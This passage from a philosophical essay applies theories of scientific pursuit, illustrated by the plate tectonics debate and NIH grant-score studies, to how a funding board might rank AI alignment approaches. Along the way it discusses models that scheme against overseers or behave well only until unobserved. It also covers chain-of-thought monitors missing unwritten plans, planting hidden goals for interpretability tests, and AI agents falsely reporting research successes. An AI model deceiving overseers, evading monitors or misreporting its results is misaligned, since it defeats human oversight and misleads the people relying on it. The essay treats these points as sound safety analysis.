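The ideals conflict partly because people expect harm from different sources. Some harm comes from incompetence, as when a model repeats misinformation, and some would come from a capable model pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers can therefore disagree about training models not to make false statements, since this reduces the first kind of harm but may increase the second.

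Another cause is that it is much easier to test whether a model does one desirable thing than whether it avoids every undesirable one. Jha and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models made up information more often on one test than the earlier GPT-4.5 did. Developers can raise a model's mathematics scores and find that it has become less truthful about other things.

The following table applies the three ideals to some of the paper's examples.

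| What developers do | Task reliability | Social judiciousness | Takeover avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model to make fewer false statements | Better | Better | Possibly worse |
| Build a recommender system that gets more clicks | Better | Possibly worse | Unclear |
| Train a model's written reasoning to look inoffensive | Better | Unclear | Possibly worse |
| Filter harmful material out of the training data | Small cost | Better | Better |

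This affects approach B, the foundation's fast-moving candidate. Each of its six results last year stopped a model from giving one more kind of false answer. A board member who mainly wants reliable tools will add all six to B's score. One who fears an AI takeover may add nothing, or even subtract from the score. Laudan expected scientists to disagree about how much a solved problem should weigh, but his formula counts every solved problem in a theory's favour, and the board members disagree about whether B's results count in its favour at all.

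Such conflicts may be rare, and most good alignment work may serve all three ideals. Jha and colleagues agree that some does, such as data filtering and outside evaluations of models, but reply that anyone who thinks the ideals are broadly compatible still has to argue for it. That is fair, but most of their examples show only that conflicts are possible. They propose measuring how often methods that reduce false statements also improve the abilities a model would need to scheme against its overseers. If the effect is tiny, the worried board member has little reason to mark B down.

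Evidence could narrow the disagreement in another way. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must mostly think it implausible. Jha and colleagues point out that this is a disagreement about facts. It may be hard to resolve, but the board can investigate it as well as its members' values.

### Is there anything to solve?

Großmann is more pessimistic, arguing that even if people could agree on a target, nobody could generally guarantee that a complex AI system would meet it in every situation. Part of the argument is mathematical. For simple neural networks, deciding whether the network satisfies an alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. For systems that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, so no procedure always gives the right answer.

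These results concern the worst case, so they do not rule out proving that a particular system has a particular property. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives can be met under restricted conditions. Some would settle for less than a guarantee, but Großmann replies that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

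Laudan would probably not have found this very troubling, since he had already given up truth as the aim of science. The board could likewise give up on finding a permanent solution to alignment and count the narrower problems that get solved. But it should write down in advance what a solution must achieve, because, as Großmann warns, people can call almost any harmful outcome "unintended" afterwards. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later caused great harm, someone judging by results alone could call that system misaligned, even though it had done what its users wanted.

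Großmann has another, more damaging objection to the count. Laudan's formula adds up solved problems as though each solution kept its value when combined with the others, but Großmann argues that systems that behave well separately may behave badly together. For example, Shen and colleagues built groups of agents from models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for its model Claude. The groups achieved business goals more effectively than individual models did, but followed the ethical principles less well. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies still give the board a reason to test solutions in combination before counting them.

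### Agreement without shared standards

Laudan and Laudan thought researchers could agree on which approach is best even if they applied different standards. But they also used such differences to explain why a few scientists take up a new theory before the rest.

Laudan and Laudan used the idea of *dominance* to explain how the others come to accept the theory. A theory dominates its rivals if it is better than them by every standard that people in the field use. Scientists can then all prefer the same theory for different reasons, without settling which standard is right.

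Three geologists might judge a theory by different standards. Ann is satisfied if it explains the known facts better than its rivals do. Ben also wants it to connect facts from several fields. Carla wants all this and a successful prediction of something nobody had observed. A new theory may satisfy Ann in its first year and Carla only after forty, but once it satisfies Carla, it satisfies all three. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, an undated review of the literature, Laudan and Laudan treated successful new predictions as the strictest standard and held that consensus arrives when a theory meets it. This amounts to dominance if the standards are nested, as they are in this example.

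### Continental drift

Their main example was continental drift. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single land mass and had since moved apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America matched, and so did rock sequences and many fossils on the two sides of the Atlantic. Traces of ancient ice sheets in South Africa, India, Australia and South America were also hard to explain if those places had never moved. But Wegener could not explain what moved the continents. He suggested forces that critics found far too weak to push them through the ocean floor, and by the 1940s he had few followers.

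New evidence about continental drift arrived in the 1950s. Lava becomes weakly magnetic as it cools and preserves the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time, so geologists can use old rocks to work out where the magnetic pole was. Keith Runcorn's group in Newcastle first tried to explain the results by supposing that the pole had moved and the continents had not. To support this, they studied rocks from North America. The pole had moved, but the American rocks gave a different path for it from the European ones, and the difference disappeared if the two continents had once been joined. Runcorn came to accept that the continents had moved, but most geologists still did not.

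In 1960 Harry Hess suggested that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, saw that if Hess was right, the rocks on either side of a ridge should show matching stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, because the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. In 1966 Walter Pitman presented a survey of a Pacific ridge with strikingly symmetrical stripes. Later that year Lynn Sykes confirmed another prediction, about how the sea floor moves along the fractures between ridges. By the spring of 1967 opinion among American geologists was changing rapidly.

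The history fits the model quite well at first sight. A few geologists accepted continental drift on evidence that most found too weak, and the rest followed when its predictions succeeded.

### Did plate tectonics really dominate?

Kaiser (1993), in *Philosophers Adrift?*, replied that the episode does not fit the model and, on closer examination, seems to weaken it. Geologists with identical standards could still disagree, because the evidence depended on theory. To find an ancient pole from a rock, for example, a researcher had to make assumptions about the ancient magnetic field. Geologists could disagree about those assumptions, and many outside the specialty could not judge them at all. On Kaiser's account, much more precise measurements, such as those of the sea floor, brought agreement by leaving less room for interpretation.

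Other parts of the history also fit the model less neatly. A rival theory, that the Earth had expanded, could explain Pitman's stripes too. The historian Homer LeGrand thought it lost partly because its supporters were few, had little authority and were inactive in the years that mattered. If he is right, plate tectonics may have won before it was better by every standard. The sociologist John Stewart found that geologists who knew the rocks of the Southern Hemisphere were more likely to support drift, and that those with more publications were less likely to. Familiarity with the evidence and an interest in defending earlier work may explain some of the disagreement that Laudan and Laudan attributed to different standards.

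*The Devil is in the (historical) details* raises a similar problem for the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who also used plate tectonics as a model of proper consensus. She required the winning theory to have all the available empirical successes, but arguably no theory has ever met that requirement, including plate tectonics. Dominance is less demanding, since a theory can be best by every standard without explaining everything its rivals explain. But both accounts make the end of the debate seem more clear-cut than it was.

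Kaiser's criticism doesn't rule out dominance as a route to agreement, even if geologists took a different one. The geologists' experience also bears on how researchers choose problems. D. P. McKenzie, who helped to introduce the idea of plates, argued that the ocean floor gave clear evidence because it is rigid, whereas continents deform in complicated ways. Geologists had studied the continents for decades because they could reach them. Better instruments then gave them access to the ocean floor, where the answer was much easier to see. This supports Wentworth's suspicion of convenient problems, but it also supports the reply to him, since the geologists made progress by finding something they could measure well.

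### Could an alignment approach dominate?

An approach could probably dominate on a narrow problem. If two methods are meant to detect a certain kind of dishonest answer in the same cases, and one catches more of them with fewer false alarms and fewer resources, researchers with different priorities may well agree that it is better. Dominating the whole field is much harder because the three ideals are not nested like the geologists' standards. An approach that satisfies the person who most fears a takeover might not satisfy the person who worries about inequality, and may even make that person harder to satisfy.

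Helping by every standard is also not enough for an approach to dominate. Suppose three approaches each score 9 on a different ideal and 1 on the other two, while a fourth scores 4 on all three. The fourth has the highest total, 12 against 11, and nobody objects to it. But it isn't the best by anyone's standard, so it does not dominate. Data filtering might be such an approach. The board may have good reasons to fund it, but a member who cares about only one of the ideals would still prefer to concentrate on something else.

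Successful predictions might reduce the disagreement. Before developers train a more capable model, supporters of an approach could state which failures their method will detect in it and which it will miss. If they were right about several generations of models while their rivals were wrong, some sceptics would probably change their minds, much as Runcorn did. This test is realistic because new models appear often, and each one lets researchers check some claims that had been about future systems.

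Someone worried about takeover could still object that a sufficiently capable system might behave well only until it no longer had to, whereas the magnetism of sea-floor rocks doesn't depend on whether a geologist is studying them. For this critic, a long run of correct predictions about cooperative or clumsy models may be weak evidence about a deceptive and skilful one. The strictest standard might then be impossible to meet in time to matter, and a field that had to wait for dominance before concentrating its effort could wait indefinitely.

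The geologist J. Tuzo Wilson worked on theories without waiting for them to be accepted. In the late 1950s and early 1960s he pursued three incompatible ones at once: that the Earth was contracting, that it was expanding, and that currents inside it moved the continents. His work on the currents led him to the basic idea of plate tectonics.

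## What makes an unproven approach worth developing?

Laudan's rule for pursuit cannot rank approaches that have no record of solved problems. Since the 1970s, philosophers have looked for signs that a theory is promising before it succeeds. Some listed these signs, while others followed Charles Sanders Peirce, who weighed what researchers might learn from a project against the resources it would require.

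### Fertility, proven and untested

In 1976 Ernan McMullin distinguished two senses in which scientists might call a theory fertile. Its *proven fertility* is what it has already achieved, including how well it has dealt with anomalies, and this counts towards accepting it. Its *untested fertility* is its potential to solve outstanding problems, connect separate fields or open up new ones. As Fischer points out, untested fertility is what Laudan's rule leaves out, but McMullin did not explain what gives a theory this potential or how anyone could detect it. He also separated a theory's record from its prospects too sharply, since a good record is surely some evidence of good prospects.

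In 1992 Whitt combined Laudan's idea with McMullin's. On her account, some signs of a theory's promise are *historical*. Researchers may have refined its concepts, borrowed from other fields and used it to explain very different phenomena. Its solutions may also have become more accurate, or spread to new kinds of problems without ad hoc assumptions. The condition about ad hoc assumptions addresses Moser's complaint that Laudan's formula rewards patches.

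Other signs are *formal*, meaning features the theory already has that suggest what researchers could do next. Even a brand-new theory can have them. One is a good analogy, such as Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the hydrogen atom to the Solar System, with a heavy nucleus in place of the Sun and a light electron in place of a planet. Whitt thought such an analogy is powerful if scientists understand the familiar side well, the theory behind it is well established, and it is clear which part corresponds to which. Whitt also thought the analogy is a sign of promise only until scientists have worked out everything the two sides have in common.

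Whitt does not discuss alignment, but her four conditions are easy to apply to it. In debate, a proposed method of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, as lawyers do in court. People understand trials fairly well, though they disagree about how reliably trials find the truth. The systems correspond to the lawyers, but nothing obviously corresponds to the penalties for lying to a court. The analogy does best on the last condition, because nobody knows whether a judge can still choose well when both sides know far more than she does. Researchers can study this by giving judges less and less information. So the analogy is poor evidence that debate works, but it suggests a good series of experiments.

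Whitt's other formal sign is a good experimental strategy, such as Dalton's assumption that compounds are as simple as possible. A powerful new instrument can also make a theory more promising. Fischer finds this part of the account underdeveloped because Whitt does not say what makes an instrument powerful or an assumption fruitful. A theory may offer many suggestions and still give experimenters nothing to do if testing it requires a machine they cannot build. With current technology, for example, physicists would need a collider about ten million kilometres in size to probe directly the energies at which gravity becomes important for particles.

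### How to judge a sketch

*Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach* presents an account that Šešelja developed with Christian Straßer. They start from the view that a theory deserves acceptance if it is *coherent*, meaning roughly that it does not contradict itself, its parts support each other and it leaves few anomalies unexplained. New theories usually do badly by this standard. Šešelja compares them to a painter's first sketch. It would be silly to reject a sketch for lacking colours yet, but we can see whether it already does something that the finished paintings don't, such as showing depth.

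A theory's *potential coherence* depends mostly on its strengths. A theory is more promising if it explains something its rivals cannot, explains many different things with a few core ideas, or connects with established theories in other fields. Contradictions and anomalies matter less at this stage.

But many bad theories have a few strengths, so Šešelja and Straßer also require a *programmatic character*, meaning that the theory must come with methods for working on it despite its problems and gradually solving them. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom combined classical and quantum principles that contradicted each other, but he had a plan for a series of better models. Immanuel Velikovsky's theory that Venus had passed near the Earth and caused events such as the parting of the Red Sea also contradicted established physics. He had no sound method for developing it, and it was doubtful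 that the events he wanted to explain had happened.

Šešelja thinks continental drift passed this test early on. Critics objected that continents could not push through the ocean floor. Wegener answered with an estimate that the crust under the oceans was at most 5 kilometres thick and the continental blocks about 100 kilometres thick, so the continents would move mainly through the softer material underneath. Geologists now reject this model, but it fitted what they knew in the 1920s and gave them something definite to investigate, the nature of that softer material.

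To remain worth developing, a theory also has to make progress. Over time, its supporters should solve some of the problems they planned to solve, or at least find ways to attack problems their plan left out. For example, Arthur Holmes later proposed that heat from radioactivity drives currents inside the Earth, which carry the continents along. Šešelja adds that we should consider how many people are working on a theory, which Laudan's rule does not do. The theory of drift grew little in the 1940s, but hardly anyone was working on it.

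A board could use this test on mathematical alignment research, although Šešelja does not apply it there. A proof about AI systems in a simplified environment is a sketch. The work has a programmatic character if the researchers can say which simplification they will remove next, and how. The board can then check in two years whether they removed it. Even an elegant proof is much less promising if it depends on an assumption that nobody knows how to relax.

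Fischer raises two difficulties. First, programmatic character is not part of coherence, so it is unclear whether Šešelja and Straßer have derived a standard for pursuit from the standard for acceptance. Second, the more tightly a theory's ideas fit together, the harder it is to change one without disturbing the rest, so a theory's unity may hinder its further development.

Fischer's own research on particle physics points to a more worrying problem, which is that two ideas can look credible only because each seems to support the other. Many physicists believed that the mass of the Higgs boson should not depend on an extremely delicate balance between unrelated numbers. Supersymmetry, a family of theories that predict many new particles, would explain why no such balance is necessary. This principle made supersymmetry look promising, and because supersymmetry satisfied it so neatly, the principle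 looked sound. But physicists have not found the new particles, and critics suspect that the principle and the theory had no support except each other.

Something similar could happen in alignment. Suppose researchers assume that a model planning something harmful will reveal the plan in its written reasoning, and they build a monitor to read that reasoning. Each plan the monitor catches seems to confirm the assumption. But the monitor can't catch plans the model doesn't write down, so its successes are weak evidence of how many such plans there are.

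### Reasons that are not evidence

Fleisher thinks there are *inquisitive reasons* for working on a theory, which concern whether the work would help people find things out. These reasons need not make the theory any more likely to be true, so on his view, calling an approach promising is not a cautious way of saying that it is probably right. For instance, being easy to test doesn't make a theory more probable, but scientists who work on an easily tested theory can expect to learn fairly soon whether it is false.

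Not everything that helps research is an inquisitive reason to pursue a theory. Fischer describes Fleisher's example of Sammy, a scientist who works better when she eats sandwiches. She can join either of two labs, which study different but equally good theories, and one is closer to a sandwich shop. Fleisher denies that the shop gives her an inquisitive reason to choose that lab's theory, because he thinks the reason is too weak to be worth considering. If Sammy considered every reason this weak, she would never reach a decision, and if she considered only this one, she would give it too much weight.

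Fischer replies that such reasons are not always weak. If one lab had food and the other had none, this might make a real difference to how much their scientists discovered. That suggests that working on the first lab's theory *at that lab* is more promising. It would be odd to conclude that the theory itself is more promising, since closing the canteen would not make it any worse.

Computing power matters a great deal in alignment research, so a young researcher may have an excellent reason to join a group that gets a lot of it from a company. A board deciding where resources should go has less reason to be impressed by that support. If the board mistakes a well-equipped approach for a promising one, it will give that approach even more equipment, which will make it look more promising the next year.

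### Beauty and "ugly" models

Heather Douglas argued in 2013 that scope, simplicity and the potential to explain things are good reasons to pursue a theory, while consistency and agreement with the evidence matter more for accepting it. Simplicity may help because, as Duerr and Fischer note, simple theories take less effort to work with, whether or not they are true. But scientists can disagree about which theory is simpler. For example, Copernicus's system explained the general pattern of the planets' movements more simply than Ptolemy's, but predicting their exact positions took about as much work in both.

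A stronger objection comes from recent physics. King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, argues that particle physicists now have good reason to work on models that are complicated, narrow and ad hoc, because they have already tried the more beautiful ones without success. The planned successor to the Large Hadron Collider may not reach much higher energies until the 2070s, so physicists who want to discover something before then must use the machines they have.

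King thinks that in this situation a model is worth pursuing if it takes a radically new approach or if physicists can easily test it now. He does not offer these criteria as rules for all of science. Different criteria mattered when physicists expected a new machine to reveal new particles, and he doubts that a general account of pursuit is possible.

This seems right as a criticism of any fixed list. But novelty and testability are also poor guides on their own, because it is easy to invent a new and testable idea that isn't worth pursuing. King's ugly models look attractive partly because physicists have run out of better options. In 1980, when many beautiful theories were still untested, a physicist might reasonably have ignored the ugly models.

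If King's argument applies to alignment, the board should look at what researchers can test on today's models. This favours narrow, testable methods, even if they have no elegant theory behind them. But new AI models appear every few months, whereas physicists may have to wait fifty years for their next machine. A researcher whose idea can't be tested on current models may need to wait only a year, so the board should be slower than a physicist to reject an idea because nobody can test it yet.

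An approach can do well by one of these criteria and badly by another, which makes it hard for the board to judge. Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa, whose 2022 proposal Fischer discusses, suggest judging research by obligations and prohibitions. For example, scientists who can work on a vaccine during a pandemic ought to do so, and nobody should run an experiment that makes animals suffer unnecessarily. Either kind of norm can give way to a more important one. But if the only way to develop the vaccine is to harm animals, we still have to decide which norm matters more. Choices like this are likely to be common, because most research has both advantages and drawbacks.

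### An economy of research

Peirce thought that scientists should weigh the advantages of pursuing a hypothesis against the drawbacks from the start. He observed that there are far more hypotheses than anyone could test, and that testing even one takes time, energy and money. He called the problem of using these resources well the *economy of research*.

He also thought that scientists should plan for failure, since most hypotheses turn out to be wrong. He compared research to the game of twenty questions, in which the best question is one that narrows the field whatever the answer is. Nyrup quotes his remark that sometimes "the very fact that a hypothesis is improbable recommends it" for testing, and shows when this is true.

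Suppose scientists have not made up their minds about a hypothesis, and *p* is the probability that it is true. If it is true, research has some chance *a* of leading them to accept it, which is worth *G*, and some chance *r* of leading them to reject it by mistake, which costs them *L*. If it is false, they have a chance *r′* of rejecting it, worth *G′*, and a chance *a′* of accepting it by mistake, at a cost of *L′*. If the results are inconclusive, they gain and lose nothing. In this notation, Nyrup's formula is:

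expected gain = *p*(*aG* − *rL*) + (1 − *p*)(*r′G′* − *a′L′*)

If a hypothesis would be hard to confirm but easy to refute, it can be more worth testing when it is less likely to be true. Suppose scientists have a 10% chance of confirming a hypothesis if it is true and a 90% chance of refuting it if it is false. They never confirm a false hypothesis or refute a true one, and either discovery is worth 10. If the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, the expected gain from testing it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. If it has only a 10% chance of being true, the expected gain is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2.

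With these chances, the less probable hypothesis is the better one to pursue whenever refutation is worth more than a ninth as much as confirmation. But this argument can fail if everyone already thinks the hypothesis is almost certainly false, because refuting it may then teach them very little. The argument works better when refutation would rule out a possibility that people must otherwise allow for in their other research.

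Nyrup's model also implies that new doubts about a hypothesis can be a reason to work on it. If scientists already accept the hypothesis, further research is useful mainly because it might show that they were wrong, and the chance of that rises as doubts grow. So if engineers rely on a safety method and someone finds a reason to distrust it, the method becomes less acceptable but more worth studying.

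Nyrup first leaves out the cost of the research. Fischer includes it in a simple formula:

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

Here PW(R) is the *pursuit-worthiness* of a research project R. EEG(R) is its *expected epistemic gain*, the knowledge that each possible outcome would yield, weighted by the probability of that outcome. C(R) is its cost. The formula helps explain some choices that look strange at first. In the 1980s physicists investigated the idea of a fifth fundamental force, and continued some of the experiments even after the evidence had turned against it. Allan Franklin, who has studied the case, thinks this was reasonable. The physicists did not expect to learn much, but their equipment was already set up, so continuing cost them little.

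The formula also explains why an analogy can be valuable without being evidence. A scientist who can use familiar equations in a new field doesn't have to invent new ones, so the research takes fewer resources.

### Why a long shot can be the better choice

Take the foundation's approaches A and B again, but this time with invented estimates of their prospects instead of their records.

| | A | B |
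|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 15% |
| Gain from success | 10 | 60 |
| Gain from failure | 0 | 2 |
| Expected gain | 6 | 10.7 |
| Cost | 3 | 4 |
| Pursuit-worthiness | 3 | 6.7 |

A's expected gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so after subtracting the cost of 3 it scores 3. B's expected gain is 0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 2 = 10.7, so after subtracting the cost of 4 it scores 6.7. B is probably wrong, and the board would not be justified in accepting it, but it is still the better approach to pursue. Most of B's expected gain, 9 of the 10.7, comes from the small chance of a very large gain. The other 1.7 comes from the 2 it yields if it fails, which is very likely.

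This result depends heavily on estimates that the board may have little ability to make. If B's chance of success is 10% instead of 15% and success is worth 40 instead of 60, B scores 1.8 and A is the better choice. People who propose a long shot have a motive to overstate both numbers.

Duerr and Fischer distinguish two ways of using such a comparison. In the *absolute* sense, a project is worth pursuing if its expected gains justify its costs, so A and B both qualify. In the *comparative* sense, a project is more worth pursuing than another if it offers a better balance of gains and costs, so B ranks above A. Many arguments about research funding confuse the two. A's supporters may prove that their work is well worth its cost, but B's supporters can accept this and still argue that the money should go to B.

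The approach that compares best with the others may still not be the best use of a budget. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer point out in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that the most promising project may use up all the money, while two others together would do more good. For example, if the board has 4 to spend, it could fund B, which scores 6.7, or two approaches that cost 2 each and score 4 each, for a total of 8 if their gains add up.

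### What the formula leaves out

Scientists do not measure knowledge in dollars, so it is unclear how to subtract a cost from it. In the example, one unit of cost cancels one unit of gain. If it cancelled 2.5 units, A would score −1.5 and B would score 0.7, so only B would be worth pursuing. At 3 units, neither would be worth pursuing. A would score higher than B only above 4.7 units, when both would still cost more than they were worth. So the board could be confident that B is better than A without knowing whether either is worth its cost.

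Nyrup considers dividing the gain by the cost, which avoids the need for a common unit. B still scores higher, with about 2.7 units of gain per unit of cost against A's 2. But this method misranks projects that people expect to do more harm than good. A project with an expected gain of −6 scores −3 if it costs 2 and −2 if it costs 3, so wasting more money on it would improve its score. He also discusses fixing the budget first, then choosing the set of projects within it that has the highest expected gain. This is probably closest to what funders do.

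Duerr and Fischer try to compare the benefits and drawbacks of pursuing an idea without a common unit. The benefits are the likely virtues of the resulting theory, such as accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to unify different phenomena. The drawbacks are mostly mental effort, which is lower if the idea is simple or familiar. An impartial and knowledgeable scientist uses her judgement to weigh these. To keep this from being arbitrary, Duerr and Fischer require her to check her weights against examples of excellent science and her general views about what science is for, and to adjust all three until they are consistent.

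Duerr and Fischer allow that reasonable scientists will sometimes disagree, but expect most of them to choose similar examples, such as relativity or the modern theory of evolution, and so to end up with similar weights. This is plausible for physics or biology, but alignment researchers would find it much harder to agree on a list of great successes, so there is less reason to expect their weights to converge. Duerr and Fischer also deliberately set aside money and equipment, so their account omits much of what a funder pays for.

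A second difficulty is that people can only assign probabilities to outcomes they have thought of. Runcorn's group, for example, studied American rocks to defend the idea of fixed continents and found evidence against it. A funder who listed only the outcomes the group hoped for would have missed the one that made the work important.

Some outcomes are also harmful. Šešelja and colleagues distinguish *epistemic* pursuit-worthiness, which concerns only knowledge, from *practical* pursuit-worthiness, which includes moral and social goals. A physicist could think that theories of the nucleus were worth developing but nuclear weapons were not, even though developing the weapons also provided evidence for the theories. Fischer's formula covers only epistemic pursuit-worthiness, so an alignment project that taught researchers a great deal could score well even if it also helped someone build a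 more dangerous model. A board that cares about safety therefore has to account for those harms separately.

The standards can change during the work, too. For decades, many particle physicists thought a new theory was more valuable if it avoided delicate coincidences between numbers. They gave that standard less weight when the particles they expected did not appear. Someone who scored a ten-year project at the start would have used values that many of the physicists no longer held at the end. The board cannot avoid this, but it can write down what it hopes to gain from each approach and why, so that it can later distinguish an approach that failed from one whose goals it no longer values.

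For these reasons, Duerr and Fischer do not expect anyone to calculate exact scores. They use the economic framework mainly to make people state the benefits and costs they expect, and who is judging them. King is more sceptical of formal models. He thinks the interesting question is how scientists arrive at the numbers, and that combining novelty and ease of testing into a single estimate of value obscures this.

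### Research that pays off either way

Sometimes there is no need to estimate the chance of success, because the research will be valuable whether it succeeds or fails. Physicists call this kind of argument a *no-lose theorem*. The search for the Higgs boson is the usual example. According to Duerr and Fischer, from the 1980s until the discovery in 2012 physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the particle or ruled it out. Finding it would fill the last gap in the standard theory, and ruling it out would show that the theory was wrong about something basic.

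In the formula, every possible outcome of such a project is worth more than the project costs. If success and failure would each yield 8 and the work costs 3, the project scores 5 however likely it is to succeed. This helps greatly when people disagree about the probabilities. The project is worth pursuing in the absolute sense, but it isn't necessarily the best choice, since B scores 6.7 even though B isn't guaranteed to be worth its cost.

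The argument fails if the result could be inconclusive. The collider was powerful enough to settle the question about the Higgs boson. King notes that no argument of this kind is widely accepted for its proposed successor, because the standard theory might remain accurate far beyond the energies the new machine could reach. If physicists found nothing, they would not know whether there was nothing to find or they needed a bigger machine.

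Alignment researchers could try to design no-lose experiments. For example, one team could train a model to have a hidden goal, and another could look for it with an interpretability method. If the second team finds the goal, the method works in at least one case. If it doesn't, that seems to show a weakness in the method, though the method's supporters may reply that the team was inexperienced or that a deliberately planted goal is unlike one that arises by accident. The experiment is therefore no-lose only if both sides agree beforehand on what a failure would mean.

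### When AI does the research

So far the costs have been fixed, but AI systems that can do research may lower them. If they halved every cost, B would still rank above A, with a score of 8.7 to A's 4.5. Even if A became free while B still cost 4, A would score 6, below B's 6.7. Lower costs would mainly affect approaches that were not quite worth pursuing before, including some long shots. An approach with a 5% chance of a gain of 40, no gain from failure and a cost of 3 scores −1, but at half the cost it scores 0.5 and becomes worth trying.

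AI is unlikely to reduce the effort of every part of research equally. Suppose AI agents could do all the engineering for a study, but experts in the field still had to reject most of the agents' conclusions. AI would then save more effort in building and running experiments than in deciding what to try and what the results mean.

This would favour approaches that consist mostly of engineering, such as running many tests on existing models. They would become cheaper, and so more worth pursuing, even if researchers learned no more from them than before. An approach that depends on a few people thinking hard about a conceptual problem would gain less. The board might then see good reason to move money towards the kind of convenient problem that Wentworth worried about.

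Cheaper research can also be less reliable, which lowers its expected gain. Suppose AI agents reduce the cost of B from 4 to 1, but in one out of five cases where B fails, they report a success and the researchers believe them. If each false success does 30 units of harm, the expected gain falls from 10.7 to about 5.3, and B's score falls from 6.7 to about 4.3 despite the lower cost. If better checking reduced the false successes to one failure in twenty, B's score would rise to about 8.3, before counting the cost of the checks. The board could spend up to about 1.6 on them and still do better than without AI.

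## Can anyone tell in advance which approach is promising?

A real board has to estimate the chances of success for A and B, usually by asking experts to read and score the proposals. Those scores are useful only if they correlate with how the research turns out. Researchers have tested this for medical grants and machine learning ideas, and the results are not very encouraging.

Paul Feyerabend thought that only research on a theory could show how well it performs. According to Fischer, this seems to create a dilemma, because scientists can take up a new theory only out of hope and turn it down only out of a superstition that it would not have been worth the effort.

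Fischer thinks the dilemma is only apparent, because a good analogy or a workable plan can give scientists a reason to expect success. But a sensible reason can still be a poor guide, as particle physicists found when the new particles they expected did not appear. Answering Feyerabend therefore requires showing that projects with these signs of promise do better than projects without them.

### Luxury and urgent science

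In a 2022 argument that Fischer discusses, the philosopher Jamie Shaw took Feyerabend's worry further. His *equivalence principle* reads: "We can treat all research proposals as equally viable forerunners of success". If the principle holds, choosing between two proposals is a matter of taste, and no criterion of pursuit-worthiness can improve on taste.

Shaw thinks that promise is unpredictable only in what he calls *luxury science*, which is research without a deadline, such as experimental tests of whether black holes give off radiation as Stephen Hawking predicted. *Urgent science* has a deadline set by a practical or moral need, such as a population's need for a vaccine against a fast-spreading virus. Shaw supports the division with studies that compare reviewers' scores with later success, such as citations or use in policy. He concludes that people can predict success to some degree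 less than five years ahead, but not further.

Fischer replies that foundational research has deadlines too. If physicists build no successor to the Large Hadron Collider, young particle physicists will have no experiments to train on, and the field may lose skills that are hard to recover. A project that takes too long to produce results may also attract nobody and so never produce any. Fischer agrees that foundational research is harder to predict, but he thinks this is because it often does not answer a clearly stated need. When people know what they need, they can plan the work in steps and check each one. In foundational research, unexpected early results are more likely to change the project.

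This seems right about deadlines, but it doesn't answer much of Shaw's scepticism. Fischer concludes that foundational scientists need criteria for choosing projects because they also work to strict timelines. They may well need such criteria and still not have any that work, since a deadline makes a good choice more valuable but doesn't help scientists recognise it.

Alignment shows why urgency and foresight should be treated separately. It is urgent by Shaw's definition if dangerous systems may arrive soon, and many people expect them to. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Expert Survey* that heads of leading AI companies had publicly suggested that AI could match people across a wide range of fields within two to five years. But alignment researchers still disagree about foundational questions, such as what a solution would have to achieve, whereas vaccine developers at least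 agree that a vaccine should prevent illness. So alignment may combine the deadline of urgent science with the poor foresight that Shaw expects of luxury science, which is the worst combination for a funder.

Fischer's explanation suggests assessing projects individually instead of the field as a whole. "Catch more of the shortcuts that this model takes without mentioning them" is a clearly stated need, and an expert may be able to say which of two methods will do it better. "Make sure that a much more capable system never tries to take control" is much less clear, and nobody should expect experts to predict equally well which method will achieve it. But a board that trusted only the reliable forecasts would favour the convenient problems that worried Wentworth.

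### What grant scores predict

The best-known evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US agency that funds medical research and has panels of experts score each application. The review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. The pattern remained among applicants with similar publication records, so the panels were apparently not just rewarding strong publication records.

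Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. If we pick one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

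Both analyses can be right, because they compare different grants. It is easier to tell an excellent application from a mediocre one than to rank several good ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels can recognise the top 2% and the weakest applications but can hardly rank those in between, where the funding cutoff usually falls. Even their success in recognising the top 2% may partly reflect the Matthew effect, the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit for the same work.

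The figure of 1% makes the scores sound less useful than they are. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point of improvement in score went with about 9.6 more citations, so a grant at the 5th percentile had on average 96 more citations than one at the 15th. That is a large difference, since half the grants had fewer than 128. Part of it may be an artefact, because later papers tend to get more citations and later grants needed better scores. An agency that funds thousands of projects could still gain a good deal from even a small average advantage, but for a board that makes one big choice, luck will probably matter more than the score.

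Such studies may also underestimate reviewers. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, point out that the NIH funds a narrow range of applications, and that the few funded applications with slightly worse scores are not typical of others that scored similarly. The agency also negotiates with applicants about problems that the reviewers found, so the score may describe a weaker project than the one the scientists carried out. These studies also cannot count citations for research that never took place.

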